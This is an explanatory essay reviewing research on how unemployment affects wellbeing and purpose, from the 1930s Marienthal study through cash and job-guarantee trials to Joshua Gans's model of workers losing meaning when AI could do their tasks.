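The men lost track of time. One 33-year-old described the end of his morning with the words "In the meantime midday comes around". From a hidden window, the researchers watched people walk along the main street and found that 46 of 68 men stopped at least twice, compared with 5 of 32 women. The women still had households to run, so their days were full. Many of them still wanted to return to the factory, even though working there had meant doing the housework at night after a full shift. They said that money was not the only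 reason. These women missed other people more than they missed having something to do. One 29-year-old said that "one isn't really alive" when alone between her own four walls.

Jahoda and colleagues sorted the 100 families who seemed to need help most into four groups. The table gives their monthly income in Austrian schillings, adjusted for family size.

| Attitude | Typical signs | Families | Income |
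|---|---|---|---|
| Unbroken | Hopes and plans, still looking for work | 16 | 34 |
| Resigned | No plans, few wants, orderly home | 48 | 30 |
| In despair | Orderly home, but no hope | 11 | 25 |
| Apathetic | Neglected home, no effort | 25 | 19 |

Once the researchers knew the whole village, they concluded that the two worst groups contained only the 36 families already identified, about 7 percent of the village. They assumed that the rest were split between unbroken and resigned in the same proportion as among the 100 families, which made 23 percent of the village unbroken and 70 percent resigned. Lazarsfeld had earlier put 39 percent of the population in the worst groups, apparently because he treated the neediest families as typical.

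The resigned families had no plans and no hopes for the future. The researchers did not measure purpose, but having neither comes close to lacking purpose. Of 57 people who talked to them about their future, only 15 had any plans. Yet the resigned families also felt fairly content, so a survey of life satisfaction could have missed much of what they had lost.

The cause of the resignation is harder to establish, because idleness and severe poverty arrived together and nobody had recorded the families' attitudes before the closure. About 60 people, most of them under 40, had emigrated since 1930, and they were probably among the most energetic. Lazarsfeld admitted decades later that the team's sampling was poor and that it had developed its categories by intuition. Clavey (2019) places the study within the Marxist debates of interwar Austria. Many Marxists of the time expected hardship to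 lead to revolution, so the finding of apathy was probably not wishful thinking.

### Jahoda's theory and Fryer's

Jahoda later developed a general theory of why unemployment hurts, in which she argued that a job supplies five things besides pay. *The relationship between unemployment and wellbeing* (Gedikli, Miraglia and colleagues, 2022) lists them as a structure for the day, contact with people outside the family, shared goals, status and identity, and regular activity. Jahoda called these the latent functions of work, because people take a job for the wage and get the rest along with it. If she is right, a machinist who keeps receiving full pay after his factory closes will still suffer from losing the other things his job gave him.

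The psychologist David Fryer disagreed. He thought that people constantly try to plan their lives and pursue their own goals, and that unemployment stops them by making them poor and unsure of the future. On this view, an unemployed machinist with a secure income could find companionship, set his own timetable and choose his own goals.

Researchers often test these theories by comparing people's lives when they are in and out of work. *Do workers accumulate resources during continuous employment and lose them during unemployment* made this comparison using German panel data from 1985 to 2012. When people were unemployed, they had much less money, felt much less in control of their lives and were slightly lonelier than when they had jobs. The loss of money and control fits Fryer's theory, and the loneliness fits Jahoda's. Friehe and Pfeifer (2025), in *Unemployment's Life-Satisfaction Cost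 and Loneliness*, attribute a substantial part of the fall in life satisfaction to loneliness. But unhappy people may also withdraw from their friends, so loneliness could partly be a result of lower life satisfaction.

Uncertainty about the future matters. *The Impact of Unemployment on Cognitive, Affective, and Eudaimonic Well-Being Facets* (Lawes, Hetschko and colleagues, 2022) cites research which found that unemployed people with good prospects of a new job were more satisfied than workers who thought they were likely to lose theirs. Jahoda's theory does not easily explain this, because the worried workers still had a timetable, colleagues and a job title. *Examining interindividual differences in unemployment-related changes in subjective well-being* (Lawes, Hetschko and colleagues, 2025) found that unemployment reduced life satisfaction more among people who saw little chance of finding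 work. People's skill at coping with problems made hardly any difference to how much their satisfaction fell.

Poverty can't be the whole explanation either, because unemployment still goes with lower wellbeing after researchers adjust for income, as Gedikli and colleagues point out. Both theories are probably partly right. Experiments that give some people work and others cash are a better way to find out how much each explains.

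### Unhappy workers and closed factories

Panel studies compare each person with themselves over time, so workers who have always been gloomy do not make unemployment look more harmful than it is. But if a worker quit because he had become unhappy at work, researchers could still mistake his unhappiness for an effect of unemployment.

*Job displacement and subjective well-being* describes how Kassenboehmer and Haisken-DeNew (2009) tried to isolate the effect of unemployment by studying Germans who lost their jobs because their company closed. Unemployment lowered life satisfaction by about 6.5 points out of 100 for the men and 3.5 for the women, according to Lawes and colleagues. This is good evidence that unemployment itself does harm.

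Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, measure the harm in standard deviations, which show how much people typically differ from one another. McKee-Ryan and colleagues (2005) mainly compared unemployed people with employed people at one point in time. Paul and Moser (2009) made the same comparison and also looked at people who became unemployed during a study. Luhmann and colleagues (2012) used only studies that followed people over time.

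| Meta-analysis | Comparison | Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKee-Ryan and colleagues | Mainly unemployed against employed people | Mental health | 0.52 worse |
| McKee-Ryan and colleagues | Mainly unemployed against employed people | Life satisfaction | 0.44 lower |
| Paul and Moser | Unemployed against employed people | Distress | 0.54 higher |
| Paul and Moser | The same people before and after job loss | Mental health symptoms | 0.19 higher |
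| Luhmann and colleagues | The same people before and after job loss | Life satisfaction and similar ratings | 0.43 lower |

If distress follows a bell curve, a difference of 0.54 means the average unemployed person is more distressed than about 71 percent of people with jobs. A rise of 0.19 would move someone with average distress past only about 8 percent of other people.

Some of the gap between 0.54 and 0.19 may arise because distressed people lose their jobs more often, though Paul and Moser found this tendency to be weak. The length of unemployment probably matters too, since a snapshot includes people who have been out of work for years, and Gedikli and colleagues found more harm the longer unemployment lasted. Their meta-analysis of 29 longitudinal studies published between 1990 and 2020 also found more harm among men than among women, and some early evidence that low wellbeing and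 unemployment each lead to the other, which can make it hard for people to recover from either.

Researchers disagree about how fully people recover from losing a job. Several studies found that life satisfaction stays below its old level even after people find new work, but Zhou and colleagues (2019) did not find this lasting damage. *The long-lasting impact of unemployment on life satisfaction* (Richter, Brähler and colleagues, 2020) found effects that persisted over 20 years in East Germany. Even a short spell of unemployment may do harm. *The interplay of gender, social context, and long-term unemployment effects* reports that, after German reunification, people who had been unemployed had lower life satisfaction, and the difference was similar for short and long spells.

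### Studies that measure purpose

None of the meta-analytic results above concern purpose or meaning. *Job-loss and weight gain in British adults*, which uses panel data, comes a little closer. It reports that people who lost their jobs felt more worthless and more depressed, while people who retired showed no change in overall psychological wellbeing. Someone who feels worthless has lost part of the sense that their life matters, but may still have goals to pursue.

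Lawes and colleagues measured purpose directly in their 2022 study. They recruited German workers who had registered as jobseekers because they might soon lose their jobs, and surveyed them every month through a smartphone app. The fairest comparison is among people whose employers were closing or laying off many workers. Of these, 95 became unemployed between the first two surveys and 166 stayed in work, in their old job or a new one. They all rated statements about their purpose in life and, several times on one day each month, whether what they were doing at that moment had a deeper meaning.

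The table shows how much more scores on a 0 to 100 scale changed among the newly unemployed than among people who stayed in work.

| Measure | Estimated effect | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | −4.7 | −8.4 to −1.1 |
| Satisfaction with household income | −7.8 | −13.7 to −1.9 |
| Purpose in life | −0.1 | −5.2 to 4.9 |
| Meaning of the current activity | 2.3 | −3.5 to 8.1 |

Losing a job had almost no immediate effect on purpose, on the best estimate. But the range around that estimate includes a fall as large as the estimated fall in life satisfaction, so this comparison alone can't show that purpose held up better than life satisfaction. Lawes and colleagues also compared each person's first month of unemployment with all the months that person spent in work. This method is weaker at ruling out other causes but more precise, and it gives an estimated rise of 1.7 points,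 with a range from −0.4 to 3.8. A large immediate fall in purpose therefore seems unlikely.

On average, unemployed people did not find their current activities less meaningful. This result is more surprising, because other studies have found that people see more meaning in what they do at work than in many other activities, even when they don't enjoy it. Perhaps the unemployed people spent the extra hours on things that felt just as worthwhile, such as looking after their children or learning a new skill.

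People's sense of purpose could have fallen before the first survey, when they learned their jobs were at risk. The German economy was also booming, and many of the unemployed soon found work, so the study can't establish the effects of long unemployment. Only about 1 percent of invited jobseekers ended up in the sample, and people in deep despair may have been the least likely to sign up.

People in Marienthal seemed to stop planning but stay somewhat content, while the Germans became less satisfied but kept their sense of purpose. Time may explain part of the difference. A newly unemployed worker still has the goal of finding another job. One man in Marienthal sent 130 applications in his first year without work and received no replies. When the researchers met him, he had stopped applying and was spending half the day in bed. If people lose their purpose mainly when they give up the search,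 a study of the first few months will miss the loss. If AI could do most jobs, workers' prospects would be more like those in Marienthal than those in Germany during a boom.

### Retirement and the one-day job

Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2014) studied Germans who went from long-term unemployment straight into retirement. Their days and income hardly changed, yet they became more satisfied with their lives. Hetschko and co-authors attribute this to identity. People of working age think they ought to have a job, so an unemployed man of 62 falls short of what he and others expect of him. Once he retires, he belongs to a group that nobody expects to work.

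This is the best evidence that status and identity matter separately from the other things a job supplies, because retirement gave these people no new colleagues, tasks or timetable. But a pension is more secure than unemployment benefit, and retired people no longer have to apply for jobs or explain to an official why they haven't found one, so Fryer's theory would also predict that they feel better. The study also didn't measure purpose, and someone can stop feeling ashamed without finding anything new to aim for.

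Kamerāde and colleagues (2019) found in British panel data that people who moved from having no job to working about one day a week gained most of the mental health benefit of employment, and longer hours added little. One day of work can't give much structure to the other six, but it does let people say they have a job, so status may partly explain this result too. However, people who work one day a week often do so because they are studying or have a partner with a good income, and the same hours might do less for someone who needs a full wage. This study, too, measured mental health and life satisfaction, not purpose.

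The two findings suggest different ways to organise a society with little work. If one day a week is enough, the work that now fills 20 full-time jobs could give 100 people one day of work a week each, though their wages alone would not support them. The retirement result suggests that people could do without paid work altogether if nobody expected them to have any. That may be hard to arrange, because pensioners' standing may depend on the belief that they have earned their rest, and a 25-year-old who has never had a job can't claim that.

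### When the neighbours lose their jobs too

Most people in these studies lost their work while those around them kept theirs. Clark (2003) found that unemployment did less harm to people if they lived in a region where many others were unemployed, or with someone else who was out of work. The usual explanation is that people feel less ashamed of being unemployed when it is common.

Jahoda and colleagues similarly suspected that despair might set in at a higher income where only some people lost their jobs, because people compare themselves with their neighbours. At first, one woman in Marienthal believed that her husband was the only man who couldn't find work, and kept sending him out to look.

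Other evidence is less clear. McKee-Ryan and colleagues tested whether a country's unemployment rate changed the harm from job loss, but they had too few studies for a firm answer. In 2022, Lawes and colleagues estimated that life satisfaction fell by 4.7 points after mass layoffs and closures, but by 2.4 points among people who lost their jobs for other reasons. We might expect the opposite if losing a job alongside colleagues made the loss easier. However, most people in the second group had contracts that were running out, so they had more time to prepare, and the difference could also be due to chance.

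High unemployment also makes it harder to find a new job, and unemployment is especially harmful to people with poor prospects. People who lost their jobs in a mass displacement would therefore probably feel less ashamed but less hopeful. Even if displacement did less harm to each unemployed person, it could do more harm overall. Suppose that 5 out of 100 adults are unemployed and each loses 5 points of life satisfaction, a total of 25 points. If 40 were unemployed and each lost only 2 points, the total would be 80.

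Clark's comparison covers ordinary differences between regions in a country where most adults who wanted a job had one. Marienthal is closer to mass displacement, and most families there became resigned even though many people around them were also unemployed. But these families were very poor, and they could see people in neighbouring villages who still had work. If AI displaced most workers and they still needed wages, they would be poor like the Marienthal families and have even less reason to hope for a job. If they had a secure income and nobody expected them to work, they would be more like the unemployed Germans who retired. Their life satisfaction might then recover, but nobody has yet measured whether their sense of purpose would too.

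## Whether the work matters or only the wage

Suppose that after the factory closes, the government pays the machinist his old wage for life. If Fryer is right that unemployment hurts people by making them poor and insecure, the machinist should be fine. If Jahoda is right, a guaranteed income would undo only part of the harm, and governments would have a reason to guarantee jobs too.

Researchers can ask people whether they would work if they didn't need the money, or they can give people money or work and see what happens. Surveys can cover whole countries, but people may not know what they would do. Experiments don't depend on such guesses, but they are expensive, so they tend to be small or short.

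### The lottery question

In 1955, Nancy Morse and Robert Weiss reported that 80 percent of 401 employed American men said they would go on working if they inherited enough money to live comfortably. Researchers now call this the lottery question. Vecchio repeated it and reported in 1980 that 72 percent of working men said they would keep working. The General Social Survey, a long-running US survey, includes a similar question, and around 70 percent usually say they would continue.

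Morse and Weiss also asked the men why they would keep working. The most common reason was to keep occupied, and fewer than one in ten said they enjoyed the kind of work they did. Many seem to have dreaded having nothing to do more than they loved their jobs. Some philosophers also doubt whether a desire to work is really our own in a society that praises work so much. And "I'd keep working" is a respectable answer that doesn't commit anyone to doing it.

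Lottery winners keep working even more often than people say they would if they won. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers at Google DeepMind, reports that 85 to 89 percent of winners stayed in work across several American and Swedish studies. Winners stayed more often if work was central to their identity or their job was psychologically rewarding, and older winners were more likely to retire.

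But many of these prizes were too small to retire on. The average in the Swedish study was just under $400,000, or ten years' pay for somebody earning $40,000. In one American study the average prize was $7.2 million, and those who kept working had won $5.2 million on average. If 85 to 89 percent of the winners kept working, those who stopped must have won roughly $19 million to $23 million on average. So the size of the prize apparently mattered a good deal, although most people who won several million dollars kept working.

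Winners also used their money to work less. Many Swedish winners took a few weeks of unpaid leave at a time, and others cut their hours. According to Chan and colleagues, winners spend about 11 percent of their winnings on free time over a lifetime. For a prize of $400,000, that is $44,000, or about 13 months off for someone earning $40,000 a year.

A lottery winner who keeps working earns a salary on top of the prize, so staying doesn't prove that they love the job. Studies of how winners feel are also hard to interpret, because most winners keep working. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) surveyed Swedish winners 5 to 22 years after the draw and found that large prizes had raised their life satisfaction, with smaller effects on happiness and mental health. This suggests that money makes working people more satisfied, but it is weak evidence that money could replace work.

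### What it would take to make people quit

The machinist would not get a salary on top of his guaranteed income, so a better question is how much he would accept instead of his wage. In *What is Work For?*, published in October 2026, the economist Julian Jacobs put this question to workers as part of a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India. Jacobs also sorted workers into four profiles by what they mainly valued in their jobs:

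- *Intrinsic* (33 percent): a sense of purpose, learning or contributing to society
- *Transactional* (26 percent): pay and benefits
- *Community* (23 percent): belonging and company
- *Status-driven* (17 percent): recognition and prestige

About three quarters of workers therefore mainly valued something other than money, and 81 percent of respondents were satisfied with their jobs. Yet a majority said they would leave if guaranteed their current salary.

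The survey offered workers guaranteed incomes in steps of ten percentage points, up to 120 percent of their pay. A worker's guaranteed-income threshold is the lowest income at which they say they would quit. The median threshold was 70 percent of pay for transactional workers and 80 percent for intrinsic workers, who love the job for its own sake. Even the typical intrinsic worker, then, said they would quit for less than their current pay.

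The ten-point gap between these medians probably exaggerates the difference between the two groups. If 51 percent of transactional workers and 49 percent of intrinsic workers would quit at 70 percent of pay, the medians could be a whole step apart even though the groups were almost identical. When Jacobs compared average thresholds and adjusted for income, occupation, country and other characteristics, intrinsic workers wanted only about two percentage points more to quit. The difference rose to five or six points when he accounted for workers who refused every offer.

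For a worker who earns 40,000 a year, these figures amount to the following:

| Result | Share of pay | Amount per year |
|---|---|---|
| Median threshold, transactional workers | 70% | 28,000 |
| Median threshold, intrinsic workers | 80% | 32,000 |
| Intrinsic premium, adjusted | 2 points | 800 |
| Intrinsic premium, adjusted and counting refusals | 5 to 6 points | 2,000 to 2,400 |
| Highest offer, refused by a fifth of workers | 120% | 48,000 |

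The average premium is a poor summary because some workers would refuse every amount offered. A premium of 800 a year is about 67 a month, and even 2,400 is only 200 a month, which seems very little for a source of purpose. But a fifth of all workers, including nearly a quarter of intrinsic workers, said they would stay in their job even if offered 120 percent of their pay to leave. The share hardly varied with income (21 percent of low earners, 18 percent of middle earners and 22 percent of high earners) and was slightly higher among white-collar than blue-collar workers. A policy that paid everyone 102 percent of their old wage would more than compensate most workers for losing their jobs, but it would not compensate this fifth.

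People can refuse every offer for reasons other than devotion to the work. If nearly a quarter of intrinsic workers refused, about 18 percent of everyone else must have refused, which is not much lower. Some of these people may have doubted that any government would keep paying, or worried that they couldn't return to their profession. Others may think it wrong to take money for doing nothing.

Google DeepMind supported the study and employs Jacobs. Any bias is not obvious, though, because Jacobs concludes that an income could fail to compensate people for what they lose with their jobs, and an AI company might prefer to hear that they would happily make the exchange. A more serious weakness is that nobody received a real offer. Workers had to imagine a life that few of them have tried, and a tired worker may have pictured a long holiday instead.

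People also answer differently when they think about society instead of their own job. In a survey of more than 1,000 people from 60 countries, reported by TIME (2026), 52 percent preferred a world with guaranteed jobs and 39 percent preferred one with guaranteed income. The survey averaged about 17 people per country, so it is at best a rough guide to world opinion. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge*, which also covers this choice, people who preferred guaranteed jobs mostly cited identity, purpose and social connection. Gina Neff, a Cambridge researcher quoted by TIME, thinks people prefer guaranteed jobs because they trust their own ability to get ahead through work more than they trust an AI economy to provide a stable income.

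### Giving people cash

Trials of guaranteed income test how people respond to real money rather than imaginary offers. In a US trial reported in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024), 1,000 randomly chosen people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years, while a control group of 2,000 received $50 a month. In the 2024 version of the results, recipients' income, not counting the payments, fell by about $1,500 a year compared with the control group, and they worked a little over an hour less per week.

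The recipients got $11,400 a year more than the control group, so they gave up about 13 cents of other income for every extra dollar. That is close to the 11 percent that lottery winners spend on free time. In both cases people worked a little less but mostly kept their jobs. A companion study found that the payments reduced stress and improved mental health at first, but that the gains had faded by the second year.

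The trial is good evidence about what happens when people with low incomes get some extra money for a while. It does not show that people want to work whatever their income, because few people can live on $1,000 a month, and anyone who quit would have needed a new job when the payments ended. Even if recipients had reported a much stronger sense of purpose, the trial would not show that people could keep their purpose with cash but no work.

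### Work against equal cash in a refugee camp

*The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial that compared paid work with the same amount of cash among 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh. The refugees had fled ethnic cleansing in Myanmar and could not legally take formal jobs. Only 11 percent had worked in the previous month, and 78 percent showed signs of depression.

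In an eight-week trial, the researchers randomly assigned small areas of three camps to paid work, cash or neither. Four times a day, the workers recorded what 15 of their neighbours were doing, using picture sheets that required no reading. The work took about two and a half hours a day, three days a week on average. Everyone answered a short weekly survey, which was all the cash group had to do for their larger payment.

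The main outcome was an index of seven measures: depression, stress, life satisfaction, self-worth, sociability, sense of control and sense of stability.

| Group | People | Weekly pay in taka | Weekly work | Change in index against control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 165 | 50 | none | – |
| Cash | 165 | 450 | none | +0.06 |
| Paid work | 415 | 450 | about 7.5 hours | +0.21 |

The money was at least twice what the refugees could expect to earn in a month from other work, if they found any. Still, chance could easily explain the small improvement in the cash group, while the effect of work was clear and significantly larger. Work reduced the severity of depression by 0.24 standard deviations. For comparison, refugees who had lost a friend or relative in the violence scored 0.26 standard deviations worse than the others before the trial.

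Life satisfaction was the exception, rising significantly in both the cash and the work groups. A researcher who measured only life satisfaction might have concluded that cash was enough. None of the seven measures assessed purpose in life, though self-worth is related to the sense that one's life matters.

After the eight weeks, Hussam and colleagues offered the workers one more week and asked for the lowest pay they would accept. About 70 percent were willing to work for nothing. About 55 percent chose unpaid work even when they could instead earn 200 taka, roughly the average refugee's savings, by answering a short survey. (The paper's abstract gives the share willing to give up cash to work for free as 66 percent.) Nearly everyone who had said they wanted the extra week then did the work.

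Some may have hoped that loyalty would lead to another job. The researchers tested a version of this by giving half of the participants a certificate to show employers, and it made no difference to their wellbeing. That doesn't rule out such hope altogether, since a refugee might value a connection with an aid organisation more than a certificate.

It is less clear why the work helped. Workers felt worse the longer it had been since their last working day, so having the title of employee was not enough. But they did not socialise much more than the cash group, and giving some of them a calendar of their working days in advance had no effect. These results offer little support for two of the latent functions of work, social contact and a structure for the day, though knowing the dates in advance is only a small part of that structure.

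The best clue is how people ranked themselves within their families. Men with work thought they were worth more to their families, while men who got only cash thought they were worth slightly less. Women felt more valuable whether they got work or only cash. In a community that expects men to provide, the men may have felt that they had earned the wage but had simply been given the cash. If so, part of the value of work depends on what a society expects, and that part could shrink if those expectations changed.

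Hussam and colleagues call their trial a proof of concept and warn against applying its numbers elsewhere. The refugees spent hours each day resting or sitting idle, so almost any activity might have helped them. A laid-off accountant in Vienna with the same income could join a choir or take a course, but many of the refugees had no comparable options. The job was also light and part-time, with a kind employer. All of this suggests that work would have a smaller advantage over cash in a rich country.

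However, evidence from the camp is more relevant to a future of mass job loss than studies of ordinary unemployment are, because nearly everyone there was out of work. People without jobs had little reason to feel inferior to their neighbours, yet work still helped. But a job may be especially valuable when hardly anyone else has one. Only five of the about 200 adults in each area took part, and if all 200 had received the same job, each might have gained less from it.

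### A guaranteed job in Marienthal

The best test in a rich country took place in Gramatneusiedl, the Austrian municipality that includes Marienthal. From October 2020 to March 2024, the public employment service of Lower Austria guaranteed a job to every resident who had been unemployed for at least nine months. Nobody had to accept, but everyone who was offered a job after the preparatory training took it.

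In *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (2025), Kasy and Lehner sorted the first 62 participants into pairs of similar people and randomly chose one person in each pair to start work four months before the other. In February 2021 they compared those who had started work with those still waiting. The main measures run from 0 to 1, and higher scores are better.

| Measure | Waiting | In the programme | Probability of a gain this large by chance |
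|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | 0.58 | 0.73 | 3% |
| Freedom from financial strain | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.3% |
| Social recognition | 0.62 | 0.75 | 3% |
| Activity | 0.56 | 0.67 | 6% |
| Collective purpose | 0.55 | 0.62 | 16% |
| Time structure | 0.67 | 0.72 | 17% |

The programme clearly helped the participants. A comparison with unemployed people in similar towns suggests that most of the benefits remained a year later, although only about a third of the people contacted in those towns responded. The evidence on purpose is weaker. A gain in collective purpose as large as the measured one would occur by chance about one time in six, and with only about 20 people per group, the survey could easily miss a real effect. Collective purpose means sharing goals with others, and a person without shared goals can still have a strong purpose of their own.

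The programme also raised average income from €888 to €1,280 a month, so we can't separate the effects of the work from those of the wage. Kasy and Lehner combined the last five measures in the table with one for social contact into an index of the benefits of work. The index rose by 0.108, the average of the six gains, and nearly a third of the rise came from lower financial strain. The rest came from non-financial measures, but the extra money may have improved these too, because someone with another €392 a month can afford to go out more often.

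A third group that got the extra €392 without a job would have shown whether the work mattered or only the wage. *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026) instead discusses the programme alongside a German pilot of basic income, which paid 107 people €1,200 a month for three years. They became more satisfied with their lives while working about as much as a control group. But most of the Germans already had jobs and received the money on top of their pay, while the Austrians were moving from benefits into work, so the two results can't show which policy would do more for the same person.

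### Whether useless work would help

If AI could do nearly everything, guaranteed jobs might become make-work, tasks that exist only to keep people busy. Neither trial tested such jobs. Hussam and colleagues told the refugees that aid organisations could serve the camps better with accurate records of daily life. In Gramatneusiedl, participants looked after children, renovated furniture, helped elderly residents and refurbished the local museum. The employment service had created these jobs for the workers' sake, but they included necessary work such as childcare.

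The refugee trial offers a little evidence that work could keep some of its value without being useful. The researchers found few signs that serving the community made the workers feel better, and stronger signs that their standing in the family did. A father who brings home pay might keep that standing even if his record sheets are thrown away. But his family would have to believe that he had earned the money, and they might see it as a handout if they learned that nobody wanted the sheets.

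The Gulf states come closer to a large-scale test. Before oil prices fell in 2014, their governments employed a large share of citizens in secure, well-paid jobs with light workloads. Chan and colleagues report that public-sector workers in Arab countries are happier and more satisfied with their lives than private-sector workers. This suggests that people can be content in jobs the state provides partly for their benefit. But these workers also had better pay, more security and more free time, so the work itself may not be what made them content, and they may have been satisfied without finding it meaningful.

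Researchers could learn more by paying two groups for the same task, truthfully telling only one of them that a machine had already done it, and following both for several months. If both groups had the same sense of purpose at the end, make-work would look much more promising.

### Why people who value their work would still quit

Most workers value their jobs mainly for something other than money and yet would leave for the same money or less. Both can be true because jobs also have drawbacks. Suppose a teacher who earns 40,000 a year would pay 10,000 of it to keep the pleasure of teaching, and 18,000 to be free of the early mornings, the marking and the commute. She would quit for any income over 32,000 a year. That threshold depends on what she dislikes about the job as well as what she likes, but her profile shows only what she likes most.

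The number of hours matters as well. Most of the refugees were willing to work unpaid, but their job took only about 7.5 hours a week. The British finding that one day of work a week brings most of the mental health benefit of employment also suggests that hours matter. If the first day gives people most of what they value and the other four mainly tire them, the machinist could sensibly turn down a five-day job at full pay but work one day a week unpaid. Lottery winners who keep their jobs but cut their hours seem to make a similar choice.

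Someone who would leave a job may not intend to be idle. Jacobs asked what people would do if they had a guaranteed income but could no longer do their current job. Those attached to work for reasons other than money were more likely to say they would volunteer or find something else like work. These respondents may be too optimistic. The people of Marienthal borrowed fewer library books after they lost their jobs, even though they had more time to read, but they were also desperately poor.

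Retirees provide some evidence on how people fare with an income but no job. Chan and colleagues found that retirement is associated with a small average drop in purpose and related aspects of wellbeing. But purpose often rises among people who leave physically demanding jobs with little autonomy, or who have a low socioeconomic status. An income might therefore be enough for many warehouse workers but not for many surgeons, even though Jacobs found that both kinds of worker are about equally likely to value their jobs for more than money.

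However, most of these retirees chose to stop working, as did the workers who imagined accepting Jacobs's offer. Between 20 and 30 percent of retirees feel they were forced out, and they report worse physical and mental health than those who left freely, even after researchers adjust for earlier health, income and type of job. If AI took the machinist's job, he would not get to name the sum he would accept for leaving. He might gladly give up his job for 30,000 a year and still feel robbed if the factory replaced him and sent him the same amount.

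## When the job remains but a machine could do it

Workers can keep their jobs and wages and still find less meaning in the work because they know a machine could do it. In The Straits Times' *Why AI’s gains could come with a burnout cost* (2026), Jennifer Jordan describes an executive in one of her classes who sometimes wondered why he bothered going to work. He was struggling to see where he fitted in as machines took on more of the tasks that had once defined his job, though he was not burned out in the usual sense.

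The economist Joshua Gans has built a model of how this could happen. Gans (2026), in *Replaceable but Employed*, assumes that workers value two things besides pay: producing something useful, and knowing that it depends on their own contribution. A hospital translator, for example, may be glad that patients can read a leaflet and also glad that they can read it because of her. Once software can translate just as well, the leaflet is as useful as before, but patients could have had it without her. She loses the second source of meaning even if the hospital never uses the software. (Philosophers discuss a related loss, the achievement gap, which concerns whether people deserve credit and not how they feel.)

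How much meaning she loses depends on what she thinks would have happened without her. Gans calls this the "perceived fallback", according to SmarterArticles' *AI Takes the Meaning First* (2026), a blog post that describes the model in detail. Before the software existed, the fallback may have been a clumsy translation by a colleague, or no leaflet at all. She loses nothing if she never hears about the software, because her perceived fallback stays the same. But she can lose meaning even when the software doesn't work, if she believes an exaggerated demonstration of it.

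### A worked example

Suppose the machinist could get 80 elsewhere, so he will stay in his job only if his pay and the meaning he finds in it are together worth at least 80 to him. (The numbers are invented to illustrate the model.) He gets 50 in pay, 10 from making something useful and 20 from making a difference. A machine that did the same work would cost 60, so an employer who compared that only with his current wage of 50 would expect to keep him.

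| | Before the machine exists | Once it exists |
|---|---|---|
| Value of being useful | 10 | 10 |
| Value of making a difference | 20 | 0 |
| Pay he needs to reach 80 | 50 | 70 |
| Cheaper option for the factory | The machinist, at 50 | The machine, at 60 |

The machine replaces the machinist, and the factory gets the same parts as before but pays 60 for them instead of 50. The machinist moves to another job worth 80 to him. Overall, people are worse off by 10. SmarterArticles compares this outcome to "so-so automation", a term used by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo for technology that replaces workers without raising productivity much.

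The example assumes other jobs still offer the machinist 80. That is reasonable for a machine that does one task, but less so for AI that could do most tasks. If every job lost 20 of its value, he could get only 60 elsewhere, and he would stay for his old wage of 50. The factory would keep him because the machine costs more, and he would be worse off by 20. AI that can do many kinds of work might therefore take meaning from more people than the example suggests, but replace fewer of them for this reason.

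### Who bears the loss

In the table, the factory bears the loss because the machinist can demand more pay or leave for an equally good job. But in practice, older contracts often fix wages, and many workers have no equally good job to go to. Gans finds that existing workers then bear the loss, up to their "rent", the amount by which their job is better than their next-best option.

Suppose the machinist's contract pays 50, as before, but the other jobs in his town are worth only 65 to him. His own job is worth 80, so his rent is 15. Once the machine exists, his job is worth 60, which is 20 less than before and 5 less than he could get elsewhere. The factory has to raise his pay by 5 to keep him, and he bears the other 15 of the loss. At 55 he is still cheaper than the machine, so he stays. Labour statistics would show his steady job and his pay rise, but not his loss.

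Even a rise of the full 20 would not restore the lost meaning. It would shift the cost from the machinist to the factory, but he would still feel that the parts no longer depended on him.

### The meaning externality

An externality is a cost that someone imposes on others without paying for it, such as smoke from a chimney. Gans uses the term "meaning externality" for the meaning workers lose when someone invents a machine that could do their task. A factory that develops a machine for its own use has some reason to consider this loss, because it may have to pay its workers more. An outside developer has no such reason, and can even profit from the loss.

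Suppose the machinist could earn 80 elsewhere, and an outside developer can supply the machine at a cost of 60. As long as the machinist works for 50, the factory won't pay more than that for the machine, so the developer has no market. After a public demonstration, the machinist needs 70 to stay, and the developer can charge up to 70.

| | What happens | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Factory | Pays 70 instead of 50 | −20 |
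| Developer | Receives 70 and spends 60 | +10 |
| Machinist | Moves to a job worth 80 to him | 0 |
| Total | | −10 |

The developer earns 10 from an invention that leaves people as a whole 10 worse off, even before counting the cost of inventing it.

The harm also reaches workplaces that never buy the machine. Suppose 90 other factories each employ a machinist like him but have no room for the machine. Each machinist loses 20, and the total loss of 1,800 falls on either the machinists or their employers. The developer gets no income from these factories, so it has no reason to care about that loss, and neither would a factory that had invented the machine for itself.

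Gans distinguishes between a machine's quality and the publicity it gets. A better machine produces better output, which may make up for the lost meaning. Publicity alone doesn't improve the output, but it can still raise the price a developer can charge, because it makes the human alternative less attractive.

The model also implies that developers may have a particular incentive to automate meaningful work. Employers can pay less for such work because its meaning is part of the reward, and low wages normally make a job a poor target for automation. If the machine removes the meaning, the job loses this protection. SmarterArticles adds that in Gans's model a formerly meaningful task can even become unpleasant, as a daily reminder that the worker is replaceable. If the machinist needed another 5 in pay to make up for this, he would need 75 in total, while a worker whose task was equally useful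 but had never given him a sense of making a difference would need only 70.

### What would refute the model

Gans's most doubtful assumption is that workers' sense of contribution depends on what would have happened without them. Most workers were replaceable long before AI. If the machinist had never applied for his job, the factory would have hired somebody else, who would have made similar parts. He probably knows this, and may be proud of the parts anyway because he made them. A worker with this kind of pride has little to lose when a machine can do the task. A defender of the model could answer that the factory would still have needed a person, and that being replaceable by a colleague feels different from being replaceable by a machine.

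An experiment could help settle this. Researchers could show randomly chosen workers a convincing demonstration of a machine that does their task, and show the others a machine that does something unrelated. They could then ask everyone the lowest pay they would accept for another week of work, as Hussam and colleagues asked the refugees in Bangladesh. The workers would need a guarantee that their jobs were safe, because people afraid of losing their jobs may accept less. If those who had seen their own task automated asked for no more money than the others and found their work just as meaningful, the model would be wrong about them. If they asked for more at first but not six months later, the harm would be temporary.

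Ordinary wage data are a poorer test. According to the model, a firm that keeps its workers may have to pay them more once a machine can do their job. But competition from the machine could push wages down at the same time, so a fall in pay would not refute the model.

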